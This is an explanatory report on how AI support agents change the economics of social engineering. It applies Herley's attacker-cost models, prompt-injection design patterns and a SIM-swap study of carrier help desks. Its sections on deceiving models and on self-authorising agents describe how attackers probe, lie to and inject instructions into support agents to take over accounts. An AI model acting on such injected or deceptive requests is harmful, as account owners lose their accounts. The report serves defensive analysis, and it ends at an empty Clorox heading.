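# How AI support agents change the economics of social engineering

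## Support desks, social engineering and AI agents

Social engineering is getting access, money or information by deceiving or persuading whoever controls it, instead of breaking the technology. IDPro, a professional body for people who work on digital identity, defines it as a method of "manipulating people". That definition was wide enough until recently, because people ran the support desks that attackers called. Companies have since begun to put language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, in the same jobs. An AI support agent is a language model that talks to customers or staff and can act on company systems through software tools. It may be able to reset a password, change the email address on an account, issue a refund or look up an order. An attacker who wants one of these things done for the wrong person may now have to convince a program instead of an employee, and the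 two differ in how much time and money it takes to reach them, question them and try again after a refusal.

### Why attackers go to the support desk

A login page rejects anyone without the right password, whatever their explanation. Support desks help people who cannot prove who they are in the usual way, so they have to accept other evidence, which is often weaker. Their staff also have powers that ordinary users lack. They can set a new password, change contact details, or switch off two-factor authentication (2FA), which requires a second proof besides the password, such as a code or a security key. At first, a thief with a plausible story looks much like the customers the desk serves every day. The better a company protects its login page, the more useful the desk becomes to a thief, because one successful conversation there can get around both proofs.

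According to FBI and CISA's *Scattered Spider* (2023), an advisory that US and allied security agencies updated in July 2025, the criminal group Scattered Spider targets large companies and the outside firms that run their IT help desks. The group began with mass messages that led to fake login pages, then moved on to phoning particular employees. In early calls, it learns what steps a help desk requires before resetting a password. In later calls, to employees as well as the desk, it collects the details needed to pass those steps as one chosen employee. It adds what it can find on social media, in leaked databases and through commercial data services. A caller then poses as that employee and asks the desk to reset the password or move the employee's 2FA to a device the group controls. The group later makes money through extortion over stolen or encrypted data.

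Each of those calls is an attempt, meaning one conversation or request intended to get the desk to do something it should refuse. The early calls are also probing, which means making attempts to learn what a support desk will and will not do. Enumeration, by contrast, means working through many accounts, records or agents to find which exist and which are vulnerable. For example, a thief can enumerate accounts before entering any of them by typing a thousand usernames into a recovery form and noting which ones get the reply that a code has been sent.

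Willing (2026), in *When AI Agents Take Actions*, cites a projection that account takeovers cost $17 billion in 2025, up from $13 billion the year before. That projection covers takeovers by every route, including password-stealing malware, and nobody knows how much of the loss involves support desks.

### One recovery request at two desks

NIST, the US standards agency, defines account recovery as what happens when users have lost control of the things they need to log in. Replacing a forgotten password does not count as recovery if the user can still log in with a security key. NIST's digital identity guidelines recognise four recovery methods: a recovery code the user saved earlier, a code the company sends to an address on file, a code it sends to a trusted associate the user named in advance, and a repeat of part of the identity check the user went through when opening the account. A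 company may also add its own method if it first documents a risk analysis. NIST's example is a conversation with one of the company's agents.

The guidelines add safeguards to these methods. Codes that the company sends out expire, and the company must limit how many wrong codes anyone can enter. The company notifies the account's owner of every recovery and explains what to do if they did not request it. A new recovery address becomes valid only after the user enters a code sent to that address. Entering the code shows that the person can read messages there, but a support desk would be wrong to treat it as proof that they own the account.

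A customer might call a company because she has lost the phone that produced her 2FA codes and no longer uses the email address on file. To check her identity, the employee opens her account and asks about a recent order or her date of birth, or requests a photograph of an identity document. The employee weighs her answers against the account details, the company's script and perhaps the way she sounds, then agrees, refuses or fetches a supervisor. If the employee agrees, he or she enters the new address and presses the reset button. The company's software keeps a record, and Willing notes that this record normally shows which employee pressed which button and when.

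An AI support agent handles a request in the same parts, but unlike with a human agent, these parts can be split between the model and other programs. The model receives the customer's chat messages along with written instructions from the company that operates it. A separate program may check the customer's identity by sending a code and waiting for the reply, or the model itself may ask questions and compare the answers with the account. The decision can likewise come from an ordinary software rule or from whatever the model writes next. To act, the model produces a tool call, a short structured request that names the action, the account and the new address, and another program carries it out. Willing reports that the record frequently shows only that the "System" executed a command, so unless the company also stores the model's reasoning, its security team cannot work out why a fraudulent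 request looked legitimate. The company will then probably be slower to find the trick and block it.

### Who authorises the action

Earlier support bots did not raise this problem because they only gave scripted answers and handed the conversation to a human employee when a customer wanted to move money or change data. Willing calls this employee the "authorization gatekeeper". An AI support agent makes that handover unnecessary. The gatekeeper's replacement depends on how the company built the system, and three designs cover most of the possibilities.

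An answer-only bot can explain the returns policy but can't change anything, so strictly speaking it is not an AI support agent. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), a study of ways to build language-model systems that resist manipulation, includes a furniture retailer's chatbot as one of its cases. The study lists embarrassment among the main risks for the retailer, since a user could coax the bot into saying something silly or disparaging and publish the screenshot. The stakes are higher if the bot can read customer records, because its answers can then contain the information an attacker wants.

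In a fixed-check agent, the model interprets the customer's request and ordinary software decides whether that customer is authorized to make it. The furniture chatbot can file returns and cancel orders, so a user might talk the model into trying to return another customer's sofa. *Design Patterns* suggests that the software either require the user's credentials when the model tries to act or block the model from other customers' data for the whole session. Either way, an attacker who fools the model still gets nothing, because the model does not decide who has access. A stricter version compares each message with a list of approved requests and runs only those that closely match one, but it also turns away honest customers whose requests the developers did not foresee.

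A self-authorising agent has no such outside check. The company describes the job and its limits in the model's instructions, and the model decides whether to act. *Design Patterns* considers an appointment-booking assistant that can use the calendar freely and is restrained only by its instructions. The paper rates this design as the most flexible but vulnerable to every kind of prompt injection. If such an agent handles account recovery, an attacker can take over an account just by persuading the agent.

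Fixed checks are usually the right choice for refunds and cancellations, but account recovery is harder. The software cannot ask for credentials the customer has lost. It can send a code to an address already on file, but many honest customers who have lost both their phone and access to their email will fail that test. Somebody then has to refuse them, put them through a slow identity check, or use judgement. The temptation to let the model use its judgement is strongest in account recovery, where a mistake can give an attacker the whole account.

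Real systems also mix the designs. The same agent may only answer questions about tax, pass refunds to a fixed check and change addresses on its own authority, so it makes more sense to classify each action than each product. Broad permissions can also undermine a sound plan. Willing describes developers who give a model broad access to billing systems when it only needs to read a balance. If that access also lets the model edit the balance, only its judgement prevents it from doing so.

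### Deceiving a model

Prompt injection is text written to make a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. It works because the model receives both as text and cannot reliably tell them apart. OWASP, a software security non-profit, ranks it first among security risks for language-model applications, according to *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026), a paper on the design of AI agents. Attackers can hide the text in material the model reads during a task, such as a hotel description or a calendar entry, but at a support desk it usually comes directly from the person in the chat.

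An attacker can deceive a model by lying about the facts, without using prompt injection. A thief who claims to be an account's owner and to have lost a phone isn't trying to change the operator's instructions, and the model may follow them faithfully and still give the account away. Human staff fall for the same lie. When Krebs on Security (2026) reported the theft of Instagram accounts through Meta's support assistant, Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the telecoms company Lumen, said that bots are as eager to help as human support staff and as open to persuasion. His comparison fits lies better than prompt injection, which has no close human counterpart. An employee may believe a caller's false story but is unlikely to mistake the caller for their boss because of how a sentence is formatted.

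Criminals also use AI to deceive people, for instance by cloning a voice for a call to a human help desk. This is a separate subject because it makes the attack cheaper but still leaves the decision to a person, whereas an AI support agent makes the decision itself. When an attacker uses one language model to manipulate another, the case belongs with attacks on AI support agents, because the target is a model.

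### How common AI support agents are

Good counts of AI support agents that can change an account are hard to find. The US Census Bureau's *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that 18% of American firms used AI in some business function between November 2025 and January 2026, most commonly in sales and marketing, strategy and IT. Weighted by employment, the figure was 32%, because large firms use AI more. The Agile Brand Guide's *Companies are deploying AI in customer experience faster than they can make it work* (2026) reports that 98% of organisations used AI somewhere in their dealings with customers, based on a survey by Talkdesk, which sells customer-service software. Only 15% combined AI agents with links across departments to resolve a customer's problem from start to finish. That 15% is the nearest thing to a count of agents that can change an account. It could be too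 high, because Talkdesk has a reason to make the technology look widespread, or too low, because the definition would exclude agents that only reset passwords.

The technology research and advisory firm Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 customers in early 2026 and found that use of company chatbots had not changed measurably since 2022. Its analyst Eric Keller said that many of these chatbots still mainly answer questions, while customers now expect them to do things such as update an account. Of the customers who use generative AI, 58% had used it to complete a task for them. Service leaders are also under pressure to adopt AI, and 91% of 321 leaders told Gartner (2026) that their executives were pressing them to implement it. In a survey of 199 leaders that spring, Gartner (2026) found that spending on AI had risen by 38% while overall service budgets had grown by 2%, with some of the difference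 coming out of spending on labour.

Most companies that install an AI support agent keep a human desk beside it, so an attacker can often choose which of the two to try. *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reports a Gartner survey of 275 service leaders in which 21% had cut human agents because of AI, by an average of 16.7% over eighteen months. Another 7% had already rehired people after earlier cuts. Disappointing returns may partly explain why more companies have not cut staff. *AI ROI falls short for customer service* (Gibson, 2026) reports that only 4% of organisations had achieved the return they expected from AI.

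### What a contact costs the company

Most cost figures come from firms with an interest in the answer. *Voice AI in the Contact Centre*, an undated announcement by the analyst firm ContactBabel, which also advises vendors, puts the average American call with a human agent at $7.16 and a self-service call with a voice AI at roughly $0.40, a ratio of about eighteen to one. Gartner's *Benchmarks to Assess Your Customer Service Costs* (2024) gives medians of $13.50 for contacts with staff and $1.84 for self-service, a ratio of about seven to one, but self-service covers more than AI. An even wider gap, $8.01 against $0.10, still circulates. It comes from a poll that Gartner (2019) took before companies could use language models on support desks, and the $0.10 is the cost of a visit to a website or an app.

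The saving shrinks when the AI cannot help a customer who then reaches a person, because the company pays for both. If half of all AI calls ended that way, the average cost at ContactBabel's prices would be $0.40 plus half of $7.16, or $3.98, and the saving would fall from 94% to 44%. The saving may also shrink over time. Gartner (2026) predicts that by 2030 generative AI will cost more than $3 for each problem resolved, above the price of many offshore human agents, as data centres become more expensive, AI vendors stop subsidising their prices and the work gets more complex. Call Centre Helper's *Gartner GenAI Cost Forecast Sparks Industry Pushback* points out that the forecast contradicts many of Gartner's earlier predictions.

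For now, the cost difference is large enough to affect how a company treats a suspicious caller. A thousand fruitless calls to human staff cost the company, not the attacker, about $7,160 at ContactBabel's prices, and they tie up employees who will notice and complain. A thousand calls to a voice AI cost the company about $400 and don't delay other callers, so it has much less reason to limit them.

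## What an attack costs and when it pays

Whether an attacker will make a thousand fruitless calls to a support desk depends on what the calls cost and what a success is worth. Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research analyzed attackers' costs and returns in a series of papers that began in 2010, long before companies put language models on their support desks. He started from the puzzle that most internet users neglect basic precautions, yet only a small fraction seem to suffer for it in any given year.

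### Why most possible attacks never happen

Security textbooks traditionally imagine one defender facing one attacker who will try everything, so the defender has to block every attack there is. Herley, in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, points out that this cannot describe the internet, because two billion users cannot each have a determined attacker of their own. Two million criminals would still have a thousand users apiece to choose from. Criminals who want money will choose by profit, and Herley writes their condition as

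E{G} − C > 0

where E{G} is the average gain from an attack, counting the failures, and C is its average cost.

C includes the cost of the attack itself, of finding targets, and of monetisation, which means turning access or a promise into money the attacker can keep. Herley thinks monetisation is usually the hard part. Banks reverse fraudulent transfers when they discover them, so a thief with a stolen password needs a money mule, someone who accepts the transfer and sends the money on by a route the bank cannot reverse. A mule is good for one or two transfers before they start to bounce. Cheaper conversations do not remove this limit. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) models AI scammers who talk to a mixture of real victims and AI decoys, and it treats mule accounts as a finite stock that runs down over a campaign.

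C is never zero. Herley argues that if it were, criminals would attack every target all the time, and spam would crowd out all other email.

In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2013) write out the same condition for a whole population. For each user attacked, they multiply the chance of succumbing by what the attacker would gain. They add up the results, multiply the total by the chance that the bank or other service provider fails to stop the fraud, and subtract the cost of reaching everyone. In one of their examples, the attacker looks for people who use their dog's name as their bank password. Suppose that 1% of customers do this, that a program can discover the dog's name for 1% of people, and that it can discover the bank username for another 1%. An attacker then gets into one account for every million people tried. Other attackers using the same method would get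 into the same account, so a hundred of them would have to share it. The account's owner is fairly safe despite her terrible password, because attackers would have to try so many more careful users to find her that the whole attack is unprofitable.

Many support desks may have been easy enough to fool but safe because an attack wasn't worth the hours on the phone. If so, a fall in the cost of attempts could expose them even if they became no easier to fool.

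### Scalable attacks and the rest

Herley sorts attacks by how their cost grows. A scalable attack is one whose total cost grows much more slowly than the number of targets. If C(N) is the cost of attacking N targets, then a scalable attack satisfies

C(2N) ≪ 2·C(N)

where ≪ means "is much less than". Spam fits, since a spammer with the machinery in place pays little more to send ten million emails than five million. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* (2010) quotes Herley on what an attacker with such costs should do: "you attack everyone as often as possible".

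An attack that needs human effort for each target is non-scalable, because reaching twice as many targets costs twice as much. Herley puts labour-intensive social engineering in this class, along with phishing emails written for one recipient and research into where somebody went to school in order to answer a security question. The advance-fee scam, in which a stranger offers a share of a fortune in return for help with expenses, has both scalable and non-scalable parts. Sending the opening email to millions of people costs almost nothing, but a person has to carry on a long correspondence with everyone who replies.

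*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) shows how much more a targeted attack cost per person than spam. One spam campaign sent 350 million emails and earned about $2,800. If the campaign only broke even, the same money would have paid for 386 targeted attacks, each taking one hour of minimum-wage work. The spammer therefore reached roughly 900,000 times as many people. Better persuasion cannot make up the difference. In an experiment Herley cites, 16% of people fell for a generic phishing email and 72% for a personalised one, a 4.5-fold improvement. The targeted attacker therefore needs victims who are worth far more than average, and a way to identify them. Fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth, so most people never hear from such an attacker.

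### How many targets must be viable

A viable target is one that yields a net gain when attacked. Let d be the share of viable targets in a population of N, let G be the net gain from each, and let C be the cost of attacking a target that yields nothing. Herley, in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, gives the expected return from attacking everybody as

(d·G − (1 − d)·C)·N

This is positive when d·G is greater than (1 − d)·C, and rearranging gives the condition

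d > C/(G + C)

Suppose an attack nets G = $180 if the target is viable and loses C = $20 if not. The attacker breaks even if 20/200, or 10%, of the population is viable. (The $180 is only an illustration, though Herley does use a gain nine times the cost and, elsewhere, a cost of $20.) If the cost falls to $0.50 and the gain stays the same, the threshold drops to 0.5/180.5, or about 0.3%. In a population where 1% of people are viable, attacking everyone would lose an average of $18 per target at the higher cost and earn about $1.30 per target at the lower one, even though nobody has become more gullible.

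An attacker below the threshold can still profit by choosing targets, but Herley shows that this quickly gets difficult as viable targets become rarer. Suppose an attacker can tell a viable person from a non-viable one 90% of the time when comparing the two, and the gain is nine times the cost. If 10% of people are viable, the most profitable plan is to attack about a quarter of the population, which catches 82% of the viable targets. If only 1% are viable, the best plan is to attack 1.6% of the population, which catches 34% of the viable targets. A tenfold fall in density therefore cuts the number of victims by a factor of 24. Attackers need examples of past victims to learn to choose better, and they have few when viable targets are rare.

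In "Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?", Herley argues that scammers benefit from a claim that puts off nearly everyone. Sending emails costs nothing, but corresponding with the people who reply takes hours, so the scammer wants replies only from people credulous enough to pay in the end. An absurd story filters out the rest. If software conducted the correspondence for a few cents a time, the scammer would have less reason to put anyone off.

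Low costs also let attackers survive bad luck. Herley considers an attacker who succeeds once in a thousand attacks on average, with each success earning a thousand times the cost of one attack. After a thousand attacks, there is a 36.8% chance that the attacker has found no victim. At $20 per attack, the attacker would have lost $20,000 and couldn't tell whether the plan was bad or just unlucky. Most criminals would have to give up, or avoid such long odds from the start. At five cents per attack, the loss would be $50.

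### What changes when the desk is a model

Social engineering was classed as non-scalable because it took so much labour, but attackers already needed less of that labour. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, observe that attackers used to choose between putting great effort into one valuable target and launching a crude attack on millions. They argue that language models make it possible to tailor attacks at scale, since a program can now read each victim's files. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, add that when each attempt is cheap, a small success rate is enough for profit. Both papers mainly concern break-ins through software flaws, but the argument also applies to conversations. Hetzel, Nemes and Müller-Quade (2026), in *Attack Once, Compromise All?*, say that Herley's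 conclusion about personalised attacks may no longer hold now that AI can write them.

*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) lists three things that still hold back automated attacks on people: how convincing the persona is, delays in the conversation, and access to the infrastructure that delivers calls and messages. All three matter less when the target is an AI support agent. In a text chat, the attacker doesn't have to sound like a worried customer, the attacker's program can pause before replying without arousing suspicion, and the company's own chat window delivers the messages.

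A support desk employee handles one call at a time, works in shifts and may remember an odd caller from the day before. An AI support agent can hold thousands of conversations at once, at any hour, and each starts afresh unless the company has built a way to connect them. The agent can also take the action an attacker asks for. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on personal AI agents, defines an attack by its aim of getting the agent to make tool calls that lose money or leak sensitive information.

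The attack is still not quite scalable by Herley's definition, which rules out any cost that rises in proportion to the number of targets, because every conversation with an AI support agent costs the attacker something. How close the attack comes to being scalable depends on the size of that cost, including the cost of failures and blocked accounts. Herley's formulas do not list these costs separately.

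### The cost of one success

Suppose an attacker makes attempts one after another. Each attempt costs c in labour, computing and fees, and works with probability p. A failed attempt gets the attacker blocked with probability q, the stop probability. Starting a run of attempts costs r, the restart cost, which covers any new identity, account, phone number or research the run needs. A run ends when the attacker succeeds or gets blocked, and a blocked attacker pays r to start another.

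Any given attempt can end the run in two ways. It succeeds with probability p, or it fails and brings a block with probability (1 − p)q. The chance that it ends the run is therefore p + (1 − p)q. Every attempt faces the same odds, so the chance that a run ends in success is the first part of that sum divided by the whole:

p / (p + (1 − p)q)

The average run lasts 1/(p + (1 − p)q) attempts, which makes its average cost r + c/(p + (1 − p)q). Dividing the cost of a run by its chance of success gives the average cost of one success:

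c/p + r·(p + (1 − p)q)/p

The first term is the cost of the attempts. If one attempt in fifty works, the attacker needs fifty on average, however many runs those attempts are spread over. The second term is the cost of starting runs, and q appears only there, multiplied by r. So blocking an attacker raises the cost of a success only if restarting is costly. If r = 0, a company could block everyone after a single failure and a success would cost the attacker the same.

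### A worked example

This table uses invented numbers to compare three targets: a human support desk that is easy to fool but expensive to call, an AI support agent that is much harder to fool but very cheap to try, and the same agent at a company that has made new identities expensive.

| | Human desk | AI agent | AI agent, costly restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per attempt (c) | $10 | $0.05 | $0.05 |
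| Success rate per attempt (p) | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Stop probability (q) | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Restart cost (r) | $50 | $1 | $50 |
| Chance that a run succeeds | 83% | 67% | 67% |
| Attempts, per success | $20.00 | $2.50 | $2.50 |
| Restarts, per success | $60.00 | $1.49 | $74.50 |
| Total cost per success | $80.00 | $3.99 | $77.00 |

Each attempt on the AI agent is 25 times less likely to work than a call to the human desk, but a success costs about a twentieth as much. If the company relied only on improving the agent's judgement, it would have to lower p to about 1 in 1,300 to make a success as expensive as it is at the human desk. Raising the restart cost to $50 would have nearly the same effect, even though the model would be just as easy to fool.

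The example also shows that restart costs and blocking reinforce each other. If a new identity costs ten cents and the company raises q from 0.01 to 1, so that every failure leads to a block, the attacker's cost per success against the AI agent rises from $2.65 to $7.50. If a new identity costs $50, the same change raises it from $77 to about $2,500.

Ten cents is about right for one kind of identity, a fake account verified by text message. The University of Cambridge runs an index of the online markets that sell this verification, in which a platform sends a code to a phone number. Bluewin's *What does a bot army cost?* reports average prices from that index of eight US cents to verify a Facebook account, ten for Instagram and twelve for Amazon. The Cambridge researchers found that verification costs far more in Japan and Australia, because of SIM prices and rules that require photo ID.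 But a phone number is only part of r. Someone who wants to take over a particular customer's account also needs facts about that customer, and those facts are the expensive part if the company asks good questions.

For calls to human staff, $10 looks too low, at least at the top of the market. *Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters (SLH) Kicks Off Campaign to Recruit Women* (Miller-Osborn, 2026) reports that a criminal alliance that includes Scattered Spider was offering recruits $500 to $1,000 upfront for each call to an IT help desk, with a script supplied. At $500 per call and otherwise the same numbers, a success at the human desk would cost $1,060. TechRadar's *Cybercriminals are hiring women for more authentic social engineering scams* says that the pay depended on "success and hit rate". If so, some of it is a bonus for each success rather than a cost per attempt. Either way, a gang that offers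 such sums must expect large returns from the companies it calls, and few people's shopping accounts would justify the expense.

A success in this model is access to an account, and many accounts are worth nothing to a thief. Suppose that a viable account brings in $200, the others bring in nothing, and the thief cannot tell them apart before getting in. At the human desk, where a success costs $80, 40% of the accounts must be viable for the thief to break even. At the AI agent, where it costs $4, 2% is enough. This is Herley's threshold again, with the cost per success in place of the cost of one attack. If the bank or shop later reverses nine frauds out of ten, each success the thief keeps costs ten times as much. That raises the cost at the AI agent to about $40, so 20% of accounts must be viable, and the cost at the human desk to $800, which is more than any account in the example is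 worth.

### Finding a method and using it before the repair

Attackers seldom begin with a working method. They have to find one by probing, and they bear the cost of finding it, F, only once, however many victims follow. Carlini and colleagues similarly calculate the value of a software attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and learning to exploit it. Their formula explains why criminals have mostly ignored programs with few users. A flaw in a program with 10,000 users is cheaper to find than one in a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper. The same economics probably protected small companies' support desks.

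If F is the one-time cost of finding a method and K is the cost per success worked out above, then N successes cost F + K·N in total, or F/N + K each. If F is $2,000, another invented figure, each account taken through the AI agent costs $204 when the attacker takes ten and $6 when the attacker takes a thousand.

Attacks on AI support agents are scalable to a degree, and only while the discovery cost is a large part of the total. Going from 100 victims to 200 raises the attacker's total cost at the AI agent from $2,400 to $2,800, an increase of 17%. At the human desk, with the same $2,000 for discovery, the total rises from $10,000 to $18,000, an increase of 80%. At this size, only the attack on the AI agent behaves like a scalable one. At 10,000 victims most of this difference has gone, because doubling the number then raises the total at the AI agent by 95%. Each additional victim still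 costs the attacker $4 at the AI agent, compared with $80 at the human desk.

How large N can get depends on the reuse window, which is the time attackers have to repeat a working method on other targets between its discovery and its repair. It depends just as much on how fast they work. A caller who talks human staff out of ten accounts a day takes 900 accounts in ninety days, while a program that takes a hundred an hour reaches that number in nine hours. To keep its losses below 900 accounts, a company would have to stop the program within those nine hours, whereas it would have had ninety days to stop the caller.

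A story that works on one employee may fail on the next, who is more suspicious or better trained. When one model answers all of a company's customers, a method that works once will probably work again, and it may also work at other companies that rent the same model, though their instructions and software differ. Hetzel and colleagues, who study electronic voting and cryptography, measure this kind of risk by counting how many people an attacker can affect after breaking one element of a system, then two, and so on. One of their examples compares two ways of vouching for encryption keys. In the first, everyone trusts a single central authority, so an attacker who steals its secret key can deceive everyone. In the second, users vouch for each other. On 2009 data, stealing the best-connected user's key would directly affect 965 of 39,796 people, or 2.4%. A support desk with one model resembles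 the central authority, and a desk with hundreds of employees is more like the network of users.

Herley's work on Nigerian scams includes an example of how variety protects targets. When the viable targets divide into twenty equal groups, each vulnerable only to its own attack, a profit-maximising attacker claims 17 times fewer victims than when one attack works on the same number of viable targets. The calculation leaves out discovery costs, which would make the attacker do even worse because there are twenty methods to find instead of one.

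The defender also benefits, because one repair can end the attack everywhere. Retraining hundreds of employees takes months and never quite works, whereas a company can change a model's instructions, or remove its ability to change an email address, for every conversation at once. Herley notes that scalable attacks are highly visible and alert both defenders and rival criminals. The rivals copy the method and compete for the same accounts. Florêncio and Herley show that when a method works every time, a hundred attackers who know it can each expect to earn a hundredth of the proceeds. An attacker with a good method therefore has to choose between using it quickly, before others find it, and using it quietly, to avoid alerting the company.

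### Where the assumptions may fail

The formula treats attempts as independent, which describes some desks poorly. An average success rate of 2% could mean that one in fifty attempts succeeds against every agent, or that every attempt succeeds against one agent in fifty and none succeed against the rest, perhaps because the rest are fixed-check agents. A hundred attempts on a single agent would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in the first case and a 2% chance in the second. Repeated attempts on the same agent are worthwhile in the first case, but in the second the attacker should try each agent once or twice and move on, which makes enumeration the main expense. Distinguishing the two cases requires measurements of success over many attempts on the same agent, such as those from a public attack competition. Human desks fall somewhere in between, since a second call may reach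 a different employee, who may or may not see a note about the first.

Success rates also change as attackers learn. An attacker who is refused and told which proof was missing knows what to bring next time. Once an attacker has a method that works half the time, a success at the AI agent costs about $1.11 instead of $4, and nearly all of that is the dollar for a new identity. The $4 figure is therefore closer to a beginner's cost than to a thief's in the middle of a successful campaign. Companies learn too, and a repair can cut p to zero overnight. It is more accurate to treat p as low during probing, high during the reuse window and low again afterwards, with F as the cost of getting from the first stage to the second.

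A smaller assumption is that the attacker pays r for every run, including those that follow a success. This is right if each new victim requires fresh research. If the attacker can keep using the same account or phone number until it gets blocked, they pay r only after a block, and the cost per success becomes c/p + r·(1 − p)q/p. In the example with $50 restarts, this lowers the cost per success against the AI agent from $77 to $27. A company that relies on identities being expensive therefore has to prevent attackers from reusing one after a success.

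The profit motive is the assumption most likely to fail outright. Florêncio and Herley exclude attackers who act from revenge, curiosity or a desire for fame, as well as those who want one particular person's account. Carlini and colleagues also consider only attackers who want money. Herley mentions the journalist Mat Honan, whose attackers spent several hours getting into a Twitter account and an iTunes account and then wiped several devices. Honan lost no money, and Herley doubts that the attackers could have made much from what they had. Under the profit condition, this attack should not have happened. A stalker who wants an ex-partner's messages, or a prankster who wants a screenshot of a chatbot insulting its owner, will also spend hours for no financial return. The formula still gives the cost of their attempts, and a lower cost presumably means more attempts, but it can't be used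 to predict when they would give up. How careful other users are also makes no difference to an attacker with a single target.

### What the seven cases can measure

No case supplies every number in the model. The table below lists the best-measured quantity from each case, and it omits the stop probability, the restart cost r and the discovery cost F. The stop probability is likely the hardest to observe, since companies have good reason not to publish how they decide whom to block.

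| Case | Part of the model | What it can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to human staff | p, and the gain | How often real employees give way, and how much damage one successful call can do |
| The 2026 Instagram account thefts | Reuse window, N | How long a working method lasted and how many accounts thieves reached with it |
| Exposed business agents | Cost of enumeration, d | How much effort it takes to find agents, and what share of them are vulnerable |
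| AI shops | Monetisation | Whether a discount or promise won from a model becomes goods or money |
| Freysa, a game that charged for each attempt | c | What people will pay for one more attempt when the price is known |
| A public attack competition | p over many attempts | How successes accumulate, and whether a method that works on one model works on others |
| Simulated customer-service tests | p, with the conditions held fixed | How success changes with the model, its instructions and the attacker's persistence |

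## Calls to human support staff: the SIM-swap experiment and the Clorox breach

Companies seldom know how often impostors fool their support staff, because a call that fools an employee looks like any other call. Lee, Kaiser and colleagues at Princeton University (2020) measured this by making such calls themselves. For *An Empirical Study of Wireless Carrier Authentication for SIM Swaps*, they asked five American mobile carriers to give them control of fifty phone numbers and recorded how the staff responded.

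### Fifty calls to mobile carriers

A SIM card is the chip that ties a phone number to a particular phone. Carriers let customers move their number to a new card when the old one breaks. In a SIM swap, a thief gets the carrier to move someone else's number to a card in the thief's phone. The thief then receives that person's calls and text messages, including 2FA codes from banks and websites.

The researchers created ten identities and opened a prepaid account for each at AT&T, T-Mobile, Tracfone, US Mobile and Verizon. They chose prepaid accounts because these need no credit check. They used each account for at least a week to build a history of calls and messages. Between May and July 2019, research assistants then phoned customer service about each account from a different phone. Every caller said that service kept cutting out, that the SIM card seemed to be faulty, and that they had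 a new one to try. When a carrier agreed, the team put the new card in a second phone and made test calls to confirm that the number had moved.

The imaginary thief knew only the victim's name and phone number. If support staff asked for something such a thief could not find out, the caller claimed to have forgotten it or gave a wrong answer. The callers did not fake the victim's caller ID or ask for a supervisor.

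Staff at the five carriers verified callers in many ways. Some asked for an address, a date of birth, the last four digits of a payment card, the date the account opened or the phone's serial number. Some asked for a PIN or sent a one-time code. The four carriers that used PINs always asked for the PIN first, and the callers always failed that question.

Two of the other questions were much weaker because a thief could create the answer. Four of the carriers let anyone add credit to another person's account with a refill card from a shop, so a thief could make a payment and then quote it as the most recent one. The other weak question was about recent calls. T-Mobile asked for the last four digits of one recently dialled number and Verizon asked for two full numbers, and a thief might trick the victim into dialling a number the thief had chosen. On four calls, staff accepted details of incoming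 calls instead, which a thief can create by ringing the victim.

| Carrier | Swaps granted, out of 10 | What got the caller through |
|---|---|---|
| AT&T | 10 | Last payment (8), recent calls (2) |
| T-Mobile | 10 | Recent calls (10) |
| Verizon | 10 | Recent calls (9), last payment (1) |
| Tracfone | 6 | No correct answer (6) |
| US Mobile | 3 | No correct answer (3) |

In total, 39 of the 50 calls succeeded, or 78%.

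### What wrong answers cost the caller

When a caller gave a wrong answer, staff moved on to another question, and one correct answer was enough no matter how many wrong ones came before it. Under that rule, extra questions make the desk less secure because they give a thief more chances. If a thief has a 30% chance of answering each of three questions correctly, the chance of getting at least one right is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If the desk required all three answers, the chance would be 0.3³, or under 3%, but the desk would also turn away many more honest customers.

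Some staff also helped callers guess the answers. Lee and colleagues describe an AT&T employee who revealed the month of the last payment, let the caller guess the day several times and said whether the guesses were getting closer. US Mobile staff repeatedly gave away parts of the billing or email address as hints.

The callers could not answer any of the questions at Tracfone and US Mobile, yet they got nine SIM swaps in twenty calls. Some employees forgot to check. The researchers concluded that the carriers' software let staff change a SIM card whether or not the caller had passed a check. These desks had the same weakness as a self-authorising AI agent, because the rule requiring a check existed only as an instruction to whoever took the call.

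Lee and colleagues call their result a lower bound on what real attackers could achieve. This is convincing for Tracfone and US Mobile, where a real thief could have found the answers to nearly all the questions in public records. It is less convincing for the 21 swaps that relied on call records, because the researchers also played the victim and assumed that the victim would take the bait. Staff accepted incoming calls in four of those swaps, but the other 17 depended on that assumption. If every bait had failed and the callers had found no other way through, about 22 of the 50 calls (44%) would still have succeeded.

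Ten calls per carrier is also a small sample. A carrier that allowed 74% of attempted swaps would have a 5% chance of allowing all ten. And prepaid plans made up only 21% of American mobile connections. When the team tried one ordinary contract account at each of three carriers, some of the checks looked stronger. The acting head of the Federal Communications Commission, which later tightened its rules on SIM swaps, said the study showed that four in five attempts in the United States succeed, a broader claim than the evidence supports.

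At a success rate of 78%, an attacker needs an average of 1.3 calls per success. Even at US Mobile's 30%, the average is only 3.3 calls, provided that a refused caller can try again and reach someone less careful. The experiment could not test that, because it involved one request per account. Within a single call, the caller's probability of being stopped after a wrong answer was close to zero.

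The researchers warned the carriers in July 2019. In September they opened one more account with each carrier and asked for extra protection against swaps, but none had any to offer. In January 2020, T-Mobile told them it had stopped using call records to identify customers, which closed off the method they had used in all ten T-Mobile swaps.

The value of a stolen phone number depends on the accounts it opens. Lee and colleagues examined 145 websites that send login codes by phone and found 17 where a thief with the victim's number could reset the password and pass 2FA without knowing anything else. Nine of the 17 companies had not fixed the problem after the researchers reported it.

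### The calls to Clorox's service desk

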